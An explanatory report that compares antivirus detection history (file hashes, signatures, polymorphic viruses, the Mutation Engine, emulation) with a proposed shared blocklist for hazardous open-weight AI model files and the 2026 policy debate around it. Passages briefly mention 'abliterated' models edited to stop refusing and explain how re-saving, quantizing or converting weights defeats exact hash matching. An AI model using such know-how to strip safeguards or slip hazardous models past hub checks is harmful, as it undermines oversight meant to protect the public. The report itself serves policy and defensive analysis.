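# Antivirus signatures, polymorphic malware and the case of a blocklist for hazardous model weights

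## Virus signatures, model weights and the proposed blocklist

Antivirus software inspects the files and running programs on a computer and tries to detect malware, which is software written to steal, spy, extort or destroy. Early products searched files for byte sequences that analysts had copied from known viruses. Virus writers responded with programs whose bytes differed from copy to copy, and antivirus companies have been adding other detection methods ever since.

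Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are the numbers learned in training, as files that anyone with a copy can run. Model hubs such as Hugging Face and Civitai host large numbers of these files for download. Some policy writers want hubs to refuse particular models because of what they can do, such as help an amateur develop a biological weapon. One way to do this would be a hazardous-weights blocklist, a shared list of identifiers that every participating host checks before accepting an upload. The identifiers would have to match altered copies as well as the original, because people often rename, convert, compress and retrain published weights, mostly for good reasons. Antivirus companies have faced a similar problem, and have tried most of the available kinds of identifier against malware writers who worked to evade them.

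### What an antivirus scanner compares

The strictest way to compare files uses a file hash, a short value that a fixed procedure computes from all of a file's bytes. The usual procedure, SHA-256, produces 256 bits whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody has yet produced two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match leaves practically no doubt that the file is the listed one. But a malware author can evade a list of hashes by changing one irrelevant byte.

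A signature is looser than a hash. It is a byte pattern, sometimes with wildcards, that marks a known piece of malware, and the scanner searches for it inside the file. Suppose an analyst has three copies of a virus and finds the same forty bytes of code in each, apart from two bytes that hold a changing address. The signature fixes thirty-eight bytes and leaves two open. It will match a fourth copy that has a different icon or padding at the end, which the hashes of the first three copies would all miss. But it also risks false positives (harmless or unrelated files that a detector flags), since the same bytes may appear in an innocent program that uses the same library.

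Behavioral detection judges a program by what it does when it runs, not by the bytes in its file. A program that opens every document in a folder, writes back an encrypted copy, deletes the original and demands money is ransomware, whatever its file looks like. But the program has to run before it can be judged, either on a monitored test machine or on the user's own computer, where it may do damage before it is detected. A hash match establishes that a file is one particular file, and a signature match establishes that it contains one particular piece of code. Behavioral detection establishes only that a program does a certain sort of thing. This may be true of malware nobody has seen before, but a legitimate encryption tool may also encrypt documents and delete the originals, without demanding money.

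### What a weight file holds

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines weights as the parameters that determine how a model generates outputs, and an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone may freely download. A weight file in the common safetensors format starts with eight bytes that give the length of a text header. The header has one entry for each tensor (an array of numbers, such as the matrix by which one layer of the network multiplies its input). Each entry gives the tensor's name, number format, dimensions and position in the file. For example, an entry might list "model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight" as 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, stored in the first 33,554,432 bytes after the header. The rest of the file contains the arrays, one after another.

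GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, follows the same plan but includes more description in the header, such as the model's vocabulary. Neither format holds a program in the ordinary sense; separate software reads the arrays and does the multiplication. However, a GGUF header can carry a short template script that lays out the conversation, which attackers can exploit if software runs it carelessly. Many older model files instead use pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out while loading the file.

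Three common operations change a model's weights. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data and shifts many of the weights slightly, but usually leaves tensor names and dimensions unchanged. Merging combines two or more models of the same dimensions into one, in the simplest case by averaging their corresponding weights. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision to make the files smaller. Seven billion weights take about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

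A derivative model is one made from another in any of these ways or by editing the weights directly. People also use direct editing to make abliterated models, which no longer refuse requests. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 of them on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. A derivative's file hash is unrelated to its parent's, but the weights may still be statistically similar. Researchers try to capture this similarity in a weight fingerprint, a compact set of statistics taken from the weights that stays similar between a model and its derivatives.

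### Malware in the file and hazard in the model

Discussions of "dangerous models" often confuse malware distributed with a model and weights that are themselves hazardous, which need different detectors. In May 2026 somebody uploaded a Hugging Face repository that posed as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that removes personal data from text. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the repository copied the real model's description nearly word for word and included a loader script that downloaded a password-stealing program onto Windows machines. It reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated that figure. The security firm HiddenLayer then found six more repositories with a similar loader, five of which had "GGUF" in their names. The malicious code was in the loader script, and the weights had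 no part in the attack.

A model file can also contain malicious code. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (November 2026) presents a tool that monitors what a model file does at runtime. The paper reports the discovery of four real malware samples, including a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. Hugging Face removed the model containing the reverse shell within two days of being notified.

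Ordinary antivirus methods suit this problem, and some hubs use them. Hugging Face scans every upload with the antivirus program ClamAV and checks pickle files for suspicious modules, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). However, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found no documented automated scanning at ModelScope, OpenCSG or PyTorch Hub. Downloaders can also check files themselves. The delivery company DoorDash told a congressional inquiry that it validates model files with cryptographic hashes, according to Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). A hash suits that purpose because any change to the file is a reason to reject it, whereas a blocklist must still match a file after somebody has changed it.

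A model file that contains only a correct header and correct arrays would pass a ClamAV scan, and rightly, since running it does no harm to the computer. The model may still be hazardous, and a hazardous-weights blocklist concerns clean files of this kind. *Public Safety*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, discusses the risks that widely available weights could help non-experts towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and make offensive hacking easier by automating the search for vulnerabilities. Unlike malware victims, who would welcome a scanner's warning, people who download a hazardous model on purpose want the file.

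The size of the hazard today is disputed. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, cite researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike, who said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. This shows that hackers used the model, but not how much they would have managed without it. The case for acting early rests more on the permanence of publication. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to its hosted model GPT-4o. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which is downloaded over 3 million times a month. There is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

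### The 2026 debate over banning specific models

The question became practical because American companies relied on Chinese open-weight models. According to a House report that Uren summarizes, 60 percent of American requests through the routing service OpenRouter in August 2026, measured in tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter use), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Washington first turned to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign firms that Americans may not supply without a license. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A month later, officials were weighing procurement limits and security warnings, according to an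 Axios story relayed in ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

Also in July, the New York Times reported that the White House favored bans on specific Chinese models over a blanket ban, on national security grounds. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* adds that even a recent model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks. Unlike a company on the Entity List, which a compliance officer can look up, a banned model is something that people copy and alter.

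JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, raised the objection by asking how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or "a derivative later hosted in Europe". The first case already exists. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A ban on Kimi K2.5 would have to cover Anysphere's model, exempt it, or specify how much retraining turns one model into another.

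No ban on a specific model had followed by mid-November. The administration's main step on model safety was a voluntary testing program that grew out of a June 2 executive order. The order, described in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), directs agencies to use classified tests to set the level of cyber capability at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The framework that the White House showed companies on August 4 excluded American open-weight models, according to American press reports relayed in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The framework's text was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the questions outsiders could not settle.

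On November 18, Reuters reported in *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, carried by NDTV, that officials were discussing requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, but had so far stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI firms. A Commerce Department rule that took effect the next day limits the computing power those firms can rent in overseas data centers, which may delay future models, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule does not affect weights that are already public.

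China has begun to restrict the supply of hazardous model weights. Ding and Anderson report that its Ministry of Commerce in October proposed banning exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models, and Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. If this continues, a blocklist would have to cover fewer new models, but all the older ones would still be in circulation.

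### Who has proposed a list

No shared list of models that are hazardous for cyber or biological reasons appears to be in operation. The closest published proposal concerns image generators. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, counted 23,947 models on eight hubs whose descriptions advertised a service that hub policies prohibit or restrict, three quarters of them for sexual content. Hubs removed some, and copies stayed up elsewhere. Of 8,318 such models on the archive site CivArchive, 997 were ones that Civitai had already taken down. CivArchive's archive, moreover, rests largely on a small number of repositories on Hugging Face, a hub with moderation rules of its own. The authors recommend that hubs share "identifiers or hashes of policy-violating models", track copies and pass on notices of removal. Their evidence supports a shared list for models that advertise their purpose. It says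 little about a capable general model whose description mentions nothing of the kind. (Lists of model hashes are already in some use against abusive image models, at the child-safety nonprofit Thorn and at Civitai.)

The proposals for cyber and biological hazards cover the legal power to restrict models but not how to recognize a restricted model. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, proposes banning models that fail a safety assessment and enforcing the ban through Hugging Face and the large cloud companies. He grants that users can sometimes remove a model's safeguards in minutes, but does not explain how a hub would recognize a banned model afterwards. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), an essay on biological risk, sorts possible US measures into four classes and makes three of them conditional on a government finding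 that open weights pose an unacceptable risk.

Skeptics doubt that removal achieves much. The Strategist calls it "largely symbolic", since people can share the files through torrents and private forums, though it still supports making access harder. MacCarthy replies that a ban would drive such models underground, out of reach of ordinary users. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes the middle position that controls can work after publication only at the right chokepoints. Hubs are an obvious candidate, provided they can identify what they host.

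### The stages of recognition

Antivirus methods run from the most specific to the most general, and each has a possible counterpart for weights.

| Stage | What the antivirus program examines | Possible counterpart for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The hash of the whole file | The hash of the weight file |
| Family signature | A byte pattern that many versions of one malware share | A stretch of weights, or a mark the developer planted, that derivatives keep |
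| Similarity | A fuzzy hash: a digest designed so that similar files get similar digests | A weight fingerprint |
| Heuristics | Suspicious features, without a match to any known sample | Wording in the description, or traces of an edit that removed refusals |
| Behavior | What the program does when it runs | What the model answers or does when somebody tests or uses it |

The order is only roughly historical, and a modern product uses all of these at once. Malware authors created much of the pressure to move down the table. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds code that restores it in memory, so the file on disk no longer contains the bytes a signature describes. Polymorphic malware encrypts its body and generates a new decryption routine for each copy. Defenders responded with emulation, also known as generic decryption, in which they run the suspect program in a simulated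 computer until it decrypts itself and then scan the result. Metamorphic malware rewrites its whole body for each copy, so there is no constant body to decrypt.

Weights differ from programs in ways that could help or hinder a blocklist. A virus can change nearly all of its code and still do the same thing. Someone who alters a model has to keep billions of learned numbers working together, and nobody can rewrite those from scratch the way a programmer rewrites a routine. But quantization routinely changes nearly every byte of a weight file, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

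## Exact matching: byte strings, file hashes and today's model hash lists

The first viruses that infected program files spread identical copies of themselves, so analysts could recognize them by their bytes. Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus-Antivirus Coevolution*, calls the earliest antivirus products "glorified string-searching programs" and describes how they worked. An analyst received a sample, usually an infected program, and worked out which machine instructions belonged to the virus. From those instructions the analyst chose a sequence of bytes that appeared in every infected file and, as far as anyone could tell, in no clean program. The antivirus company added the sequence to the scanner's list and sent customers the updated list. The scanner read every program on the computer from end to end and reported an infection wherever it found a listed sequence.

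An analyst can easily check that a sequence appears in every infected file by letting the virus infect a few test programs. Checking that it doesn't appear in clean software is harder, because companies can only test it against a collection of clean files. A longer sequence is less likely to appear in a clean file by chance. If the bytes of programs were random, a given four-byte sequence would occur two or three times in ten billion bytes of clean software, because four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values. A sixteen-byte sequence would practically never occur. But real programs are far from random, because compilers and shared libraries put the same long stretches of code into thousands of unrelated programs. Virus writers use compilers and libraries too, so a long sequence taken from this shared code can cause more false alarms than a short one taken from code specific to the virus.

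Nachenberg found that short signatures caused more errors when scanning for encrypted viruses, whose only constant part was a small decryption routine, sometimes with no more than 10 to 15 distinctive bytes. As signatures got shorter, scanners became more likely to flag clean programs and to misidentify the virus in infected ones. He considered false alarms expensive because someone has to spend time and money finding out whether the infection is real.

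### Wildcards, and where scanners looked

Some bytes in a virus change from file to file even when the virus isn't designed to hide. A virus that attaches itself to the end of a program may refer to its own data by address, and the address depends on the program's length. On early PC processors, for example, the byte BA followed by two more bytes loads a number, often an address, into a register. A signature containing all three bytes would match only infected programs of one particular length. An analyst can instead write BA ?? ??, using wildcards that let the scanner accept any values for the last two bytes.

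If bytes are again assumed to be random, each wildcard byte makes an accidental match 256 times more likely. This hardly matters in a forty-byte signature but matters a lot in an eight-byte one. Some signature formats also allow gaps of variable length, so that a signature still matches after somebody inserts a few instructions in the middle. Gaps slow the search and make accidental matches even more likely.

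Speed was the other constraint. By November 1996, according to Nachenberg, virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, the operating system that most PCs then ran. Checking hundreds of kilobytes of programs for even a few hundred signatures took a long time on a 4.77-megahertz machine. Antivirus engineers noticed that most viruses placed themselves at the very beginning or end of the host program, and that almost all were shorter than 4 kilobytes. A scanner could therefore find the vast majority of them by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program, which is less than 2 percent of a 400-kilobyte program.

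Engineers then narrowed the search further to the program's entry point, the location of the first instruction that the processor runs. Almost all file-infecting viruses took over this point, because this guaranteed that the virus would run whenever the user launched the program. An entry-point scanner starts at that instruction. If the instruction transfers control to another place in the file, the scanner follows it there, and repeats this until it reaches an instruction that does not transfer control. It searches for signatures only at that spot.

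This saved a great deal of time and probably prevented some false positives, since a matching sequence in a program's stored text or images no longer counted. It worked only because viruses behaved predictably. Weight files have no entry point, since the software that runs a model uses all of the arrays. But their header lists where each array begins, so a scanner looking for a particular stretch of numbers could go straight to it.

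### What a whole-file hash gives and misses

An infected file contains both the virus and its host program. If one virus infects a thousand different programs, the infected files all have different hashes, but a single signature finds them all. This is why early scanners searched for byte strings. A whole-file hash is useful against malware that spreads as identical copies of a standalone program. A published model is closer to that case, because it has no host program and most people who download it receive exactly the same file.

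A hash is a nearly ideal identifier for identical copies. If a list holds a million SHA-256 hashes and hubs check a billion uploads against it, the chance that even one unlisted file matches by accident is about one in 10^62. In practice, any false positive will come from a mistake in the list, such as including the hash of a harmless vocabulary file that ships with hundreds of models. A string signature, however carefully the analyst chooses it, gives no comparable assurance against accidental matches.

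Hash lists also need little storage or computing time. Each entry takes 32 bytes, so a million entries fit in 32 megabytes, and a well-organized list takes about as long to search with a million entries as with a thousand. The hub has to read each uploaded file once to compute its hash, which takes about half a minute for a 14-gigabyte model at 500 megabytes a second.

Hubs can also share a hash list without sharing the files, because nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. A nonprofit can tell fifty companies which files to refuse without any of them holding a copy. But a company cannot tell from a hash what the file was or whether it belongs on the list, so it has to trust whoever put it there.

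A hub can count the uploads that match its hash list but not the altered copies the list misses, because the list doesn't distinguish those copies from other new files.

### The lists in use

The model hash lists known to be in use target image generators that produce child sexual abuse material. Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, set out the idea in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with All Tech Is Human and people from several AI companies. The document sorts image models by their capacity to generate such material. Category 1 models cannot generate it, category 2a models can if a user explicitly asks, category 2b models sometimes do so unasked, and category 2c models have been optimized to do so. Thorn asks model hosts, social platforms and search engines to find and remove category 2c models whose "cryptographic hash" is known, and says that how well this works depends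 on trustworthy sources for the hashes.

Thorn also keeps a list of such hashes and gives access on request, but warns that it covers only some of the existing models. Deliberately generating this material is illegal, whatever the legal status of the model file itself, so it helps that the list spares each company from testing suspect models.

Two companies have described using lists of this kind, both in surveys they filled in for Thorn. Thorn published the answers in *Safety by Design*, its annual report for April 2024 to April 2025 (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), and states that it did not confirm or audit any of them.

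Invoke, which sells a hosted image-generation service and also publishes an open-source version of its software, says that it blocks uploads of any model on Thorn's list. It describes the listed models as verified to have been optimized for AI-generated abuse material. Thorn's own 2024 description is slightly broader and covers category 2 as a whole. Invoke says that it also re-checks models already uploaded to the hosted service when Thorn adds entries. It says that no customer of the hosted service has ever tried to upload a listed model, and that it has removed none. It has no figures for the open-source version, which sends it no usage data.

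A count of zero is weak evidence about whether the list works. Invoke does not distribute models; its customers upload them for their own use. Someone with a model made for this purpose has little reason to upload it to a service that monitors prompts and reports users, because image generators also run on a home computer. The list may have deterred people, offenders may never have tried to use these models on Invoke, or they may have uploaded altered copies that the list missed.

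Civitai is a better test because it is a hub, where strangers upload models for others to download. It says it maintains an internal hash list. Users who report a model must supply evidence that it produced the offending images. If Civitai agrees, it removes the model and adds the hash to the list, and its system then automatically blocks uploads of the same model. It also checks the models it already hosts against the list every day.

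Civitai first reported to Thorn in July 2024, and the table gives figures from its three later reports. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) covers the period to October 2024, and the next report of the same title (Portnoff, 2025) covers the period to January 2025. The counts start in April 2024, when Civitai joined the program, except where the table gives a monthly rate.

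| Report to | Models optimized for abuse material that Civitai removed | Uploads of such models that it blocked | Re-check of models already hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Estimated 5 to 10 a month | More than 400 | No |
| January 2025 | 183 | No figure while it updated its tracking | Daily |
| April 2025 | 258 | 380 | Daily |

A running total cannot fall from more than 400 to 380, so Civitai either changed what it counts when it updated its tracking or got one of the figures wrong. At five to ten a month, removals would have reached roughly 30 to 60 by the end of October, but three months later the total was 183. The daily re-check that Civitai began in the meantime could explain the rise, since it would have found copies of listed files that were already on the site. A change in counting could also have contributed.

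Still, the blocked uploads are the best available evidence that exact matching catches something. Apparently, people tried several hundred times to upload a file identical to one that Civitai had removed, and a simple hash was enough to stop them. These attempts could have come from a few persistent people, or from many who had downloaded the model earlier and did not know it was on a list. The figures exclude altered copies that got through and copies on other sites, such as the models on CivArchive that Civitai had already taken down.

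Hashes do not help to find new models. By April 2025, Civitai had received 13,156 user reports about models in connection with child safety. It says that, without formal testing of new uploads, it may be slow to detect models that break its rules. Every model on its list is there because a person noticed it, supplied evidence and persuaded a moderator.

Neither company appears to state in its answers how many entries its list contains. Civitai's 258 removals do not establish the size of its list, since it may have removed several copies of the same file. The type of hash is also unclear, because Thorn's phrase "cryptographic hash" could refer to several algorithms. The *ModelHash* page of Civitai's developer documentation lists the values that its software computes for a model file: SHA-256, Blake3, CRC32, AutoV1, AutoV2 and AutoV3. The page does not connect any of them to the blocklist.

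The choice of hash matters because CRC32 has only 32 bits and was designed to catch transmission errors. With a thousand entries on the list and a million uploads, the chance of an accidental match would be about one in five. With SHA-256 or Blake3, it would be negligible.

No newer figures seem to exist. Thorn (2025) announced that it was moving from quarterly to annual reports, and as of August 2026 its index listed no report after the one covering the period to April 2025. Thorn's *Safety by Design One Year of Progress* lists the removal of "hundreds of models" among the year's "real wins". That fairly describes what the companies did, but the effect on the supply of such models is harder to judge, because people may still have copies of the removed files on their own computers.

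An outsider who holds a listed hash cannot easily find out where else the file is hosted. Triskel Data Deterministic AI wrote in *Model File Lookup by SHA256 Hash*, an undated reply on Hugging Face's user forum, that Hugging Face offers no public way to search its models by SHA-256. If that is still correct, a child-safety group or government agency with a list of hashes would have to ask Hugging Face to run the check.

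### What the lists leave out

Invoke and Civitai say they block models that somebody optimized for one illegal purpose. Neither says it blocks every model that can produce the material. Thorn has confirmed that Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used general image model, can produce it, and reports that in November 2024 it was the most popular base model among offenders on the dark web. Civitai still hosted the model and its derivatives in 2025, and said it was working on mitigations for them. For general models with this capability, Thorn recommends taking the model down, adding mitigations and restoring it. Where mitigation is impractical, Thorn suggests offering the model only as a hosted service, so nobody can download the weights.

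A general language model that could help someone make a pathogen is more like Stable Diffusion 1.5 than like the models on Thorn's list, because almost everyone who uses it wants something harmless. The existing lists are therefore a good precedent for how hubs might match files, but a much weaker one for deciding which files to match. Invoke had a similar problem with "nudifying" models, which turn pictures of clothed people into nudes. It says it cannot reliably distinguish a model built for that purpose from one that merely has the ability, because it does not see how the maker advertised the model.

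The restriction to exact matches is just as serious. Thorn itself notes that offenders merge existing models into new ones that produce abuse material. Each merged model is a new file, and its hash isn't on any list until somebody finds and reports it.

### A re-saved file

A change much smaller than merging is enough to change a file's hash. Suppose a hub has listed a model with seven billion weights, stored at 16 bits each in a single safetensors file of about 14 gigabytes. The file's header can hold free-text metadata, which here gives the version as "1". Somebody changes it to "2" and saves the file. The header keeps its length and the arrays keep their positions, so the two files differ in only one byte out of about 14 billion. The weights are identical, so both files give the same answers when run under the same conditions.

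The two files have very different SHA-256 hashes. SHA-256 processes a file in 64-byte blocks and mixes each block into a running 256-bit value. The running values for the two files diverge at the block that contains the changed byte, and each later block scrambles the difference further. By the end, about half of the 256 bits differ, as they would between two unrelated files. For example, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop added to the sentence it begins with ef537f25. The hub finds no match for the new hash and accepts the file. This can happen by accident, since some programs write a date or a note into the metadata whenever they save a model.

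Quantizing the model has the same effect. So does converting the file from safetensors to GGUF, even at full precision, because the header and layout are different.

A hub could easily keep metadata edits from breaking a hash match. Some image-generation software already computes a second hash for safetensors files that skips the header and covers only the arrays, so editing a version number in the header doesn't change it. That hash still changes if a program saves the arrays in another order or at another precision.

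A hub could go further and hash each array separately. This would be the nearest equivalent of a virus signature, because it would find an unchanged part inside a changed whole. People who fine-tune a model sometimes freeze some of its layers, and the arrays in those layers stay identical to the original, bit for bit. But harmless derivatives of the same model would contain the same frozen arrays, so a match would show that two models share an ancestor, not that the new one is hazardous. Array hashes would also find no match in a quantized copy, the form in which many people run models on their own computers.

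## Viruses that rewrite their own code

Unlike most people who change a model's bytes by re-saving it, virus writers changed bytes on purpose. They then built viruses that changed their own bytes whenever they infected another program. Over the 1990s this left scanners with fewer and fewer constant bytes to search for, so antivirus companies had to find other ways to recognize viruses.

### Encrypted viruses and X-ray scanning

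An encrypted virus consists of a body, which does the infecting and any damage, and a short decryption routine. The infected file contains the body in scrambled form. When the user launches the infected program, the routine runs first, decrypts the body in memory and passes control to it. Most encrypted viruses choose a new key for each infection, so the scrambled body looks different in every file. Nachenberg illustrates this with a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet. A shift of one turns "VIRUS" into "WJSVT", and a shift of two turns it into "XKTWU".

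*Hunting For Metamorphic*, a paper by Ször and Ferrie of the antivirus company Symantec, describes Cascade as one of the first DOS viruses to encrypt their own code. The virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev, then at the University of Hamburg, put the number of forms it could take at 65,536. But the decryption routine has to stay unencrypted because the processor runs it first, and Cascade's was the same in every copy. Antivirus companies took their signatures from that routine and added a second check because such short signatures caused false alarms.

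Nachenberg describes a check that his company added, called "x-raying". When the scanner found a suspicious routine, it tried to undo a few simple ciphers that the virus might have used. Suppose the scanner is looking for a virus whose body contains "VIRUS", and the file contains "WJSVT". If W stands for V, each letter has been shifted forward by one. The scanner shifts the other four letters back by one, gets I, R, U and S, and confirms the virus without running anything.

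Viruses often encrypted their bodies by combining each byte with a one-byte key using exclusive-or (XOR), which cancels itself when applied twice. If a byte is p in the signature and c in the file, the key is c XOR p. A scanner can therefore get the key from the first byte of a signature and check it against the remaining bytes. A random byte matches one time in 256, so an unrelated file would match all fifteen remaining bytes of a 16-byte signature about once in 10^36 attempts. The method fails when the key is as long as the signature, because some key then fits any file. Nachenberg reports that the method often worked, since a high percentage of encrypted viruses used ciphers that were easy to undo.

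### Viruses that vary the decryption routine

Virus writers then began to vary the decryption routine. An oligomorphic virus (from the Greek for "few forms") picks its routine from a limited set. The DOS virus Whale was an early example, and the later Windows virus W95/Memorial could build 96 different routines. An antivirus company could write 96 signatures for Memorial, but Ször and Ferrie considered this impractical, and most products decrypted the virus body instead.

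Even so, some of the products they tested missed some copies of Memorial. They blame insufficient manual analysis, because knowing all the forms requires taking the virus apart and understanding how it chooses among them. Collecting samples is less reliable. If the 96 forms were equally common, a company with 100 random samples would, on average, have seen only about 62 of them. The problem is worse with viruses that change form rarely, because samples from one outbreak may all look the same.

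The first known polymorphic virus, 1260, generated a new decryption routine for each infection. The American programmer Mark Washburn wrote it in 1990, partly to show how weak string scanning was. The part of a virus that generates these routines came to be called a mutation engine. A decryption routine only has to load a key, then repeatedly fetch a byte, decode it and put it back. An engine can change the routine's bytes without changing what it does by reordering steps where the order doesn't matter, replacing instructions with equivalent ones, using different registers (the processor's small internal stores) and inserting instructions that have no effect. The engine sits inside the encrypted part of the virus, and Nachenberg notes that it is usually far more complex than the rest.

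*How to measure polymorphism?* (Bontchev, 1993) shows with several examples that the number of forms a virus can take is a bad guide to how hard it is to detect. The DOS virus Bad Boy had nine segments of code, eight of which could appear in any order. This allowed 8! = 40,320 arrangements, but a plain signature taken from inside one segment found them all. A virus can also contain bytes that the processor always jumps over. One such byte allows 256 versions and two allow 65,536, but a single wildcard signature catches every version.

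Bontchev considered ranking viruses by the longest byte sequence that all their routines share. This also failed, because some viruses whose routines shared only one constant byte were much easier to detect than others whose routines also shared only one. He suspected that researchers' rankings depended on the technique each used in their own product. The same caution applies to model weights, because one model can have millions of files with different hashes that are all easy to recognize from their arrays.

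### The Mutation Engine

Writing a mutation engine was hard, and most virus authors could not have done it. The Bulgarian virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, or MtE, a module that other authors could attach to their own viruses. Sources date it to either 1991 or 1992, and *1991 Product Launches and Polymorphism*, part of a history of viruses by the British antivirus developer Alan Solomon, explains why. Dark Avenger announced a virus with 4 billion forms in 1991, but released the engine instead, in January 1992. Kaspersky's *year 1992* also dates the engine's release to the beginning of that year.

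According to Solomon's *1992 Michelangelo*, researchers first saw a virus that they named Dedicated and soon afterwards the Mutation Engine (MtE), which came with a sample virus and instructions. They expected many viruses to use it, but only a dozen or two appeared, because virus authors realized that a scanner able to detect one MtE virus could fairly easily detect them all by looking for the shared engine. Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus company Certus, was already detecting the engine by May 1992, when The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) described it as "more bark than bite".

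The hard part was detecting every copy. Solomon writes that the better companies quickly shipped a detector that found 90 to 99 percent of MtE infections and later replaced it with one that found all of them. To measure how many copies scanners missed, Bontchev generated about 9,470 MtE samples in Hamburg, ran several scanners on them and posted the results on the mailing list VIRUS-L Digest in June 1992.

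| Scanner | Samples missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| FindVirus 4.15 | 744 | 92.1% |
| Virex 2.3 | 664 | 93.0% |
| F-Prot 2.03a | 13 | 99.86% |
| McAfee SCAN 89B | 4 | 99.96% |
| FindVirus 4.19 | 1 | 99.99% |
| UTScan 23.00.12 | 0 | 100% |
| Digital Dispatch's MtE detector | 0 | 100% |

Two of the seven versions caught everything. Digital Dispatch's developer told Bontchev that he had analyzed the engine fully and based his detector on what it could generate. Most of the other programs seemed to rely on rules of thumb. FindVirus went from 744 misses to one within weeks, so the failures mostly reflected how much work a company had done so far.

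Detection rates also depended on which virus used the engine. In a preliminary test, Virex 2.3 missed 7 of 27 copies (26 percent) of a virus called Fear, compared with 7 percent of copies in the large test. The sample was small, but the difference is big. Some misses occurred because the engine occasionally left the virus body unencrypted and generated a routine that decrypted nothing. These copies still spread. A scanner that looked only for MtE's decryption routines had great trouble detecting them, although an ordinary signature for the unencrypted body would have found them.

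A bulletin that apparently came from one of McAfee's sales agents used Bontchev's figures to advertise 99.95 percent effectiveness. He objected that a scanner has failed if it misses four copies of a virus: "you either detect it (in its ALL instances), or you don't". Ször and Ferrie explain that this standard is necessary because viruses spread. Suppose a scanner misses 10 percent of infections, and the user replaces every file it flags with a clean backup. The remaining copies infect the replaced files again with new decryption routines, and the scanner misses 10 percent of these new infections. After two rounds it misses the virus in 19 percent of the files, and after ten rounds in 65 percent. Eventually every program on the computer is infected and the scanner reports nothing.

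Virus Bulletin (1992), a trade journal, reported in September that some developers thought a detection rate of 99 percent or less was enough, because a user who saw even a few detected files would know to delete every program and reinstall from clean disks. Fridrik Skulason, the journal's technical editor, who wrote F-Prot, took the stricter view. He generated slightly more than a million MtE samples overnight, and a newer version of his scanner caught them all.

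Testing a detector on a million random samples cannot prove that it catches everything the engine produces. If it misses none of them, its true miss rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below about three in a million. If the engine has 4 billion equally likely forms, up to about 12,000 of them could still escape. Virus Bulletin also concluded that the test showed only that a miss was very unlikely. Stolz (1992), in *SCAN 95b doesn't find MtE in EXE files*, replied to Bontchev on the same point and argued that a proof was possible in principle. An analyst would have to work out the engine's algorithm, derive every kind of routine it can produce and prove that the detector recognizes each kind. This is feasible only because the engine is a fixed program that analysts can take apart.

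Detecting the engine also didn't identify the virus it was hiding. Some researchers thought a warning about MtE was sufficient, while others wanted the scanner to decrypt the virus body and identify it, because users needed to know what damage that virus did. A blocklist for hazardous weights would have to identify the specific model, because a hub can't tell which model somebody converted just by recognizing the output of a popular conversion program.

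### Emulation

Until the mid-1990s, antivirus companies wrote a separate detection program for each difficult virus. The program checked whether the code at a file's entry point looked like the output of a particular mutation engine. According to Nachenberg, a trained researcher had to analyze the virus thoroughly, the extra program slowed the scanner, and the more complex engines produced routines that were hard to tell from legitimate code. Each new detector also introduced its own bugs.

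Emulation avoided most of this because every polymorphic virus then known had to restore the same body before it could do anything else, however much its decryption routine varied. The scanner ran the suspect program from its entry point in a simulated computer, where it could not affect the real machine. At intervals the scanner used ordinary signatures to search the parts of simulated memory that the program had changed, and it could identify the exact strain once the body appeared. Because the virus did the decrypting, the complexity of the cipher made no difference.

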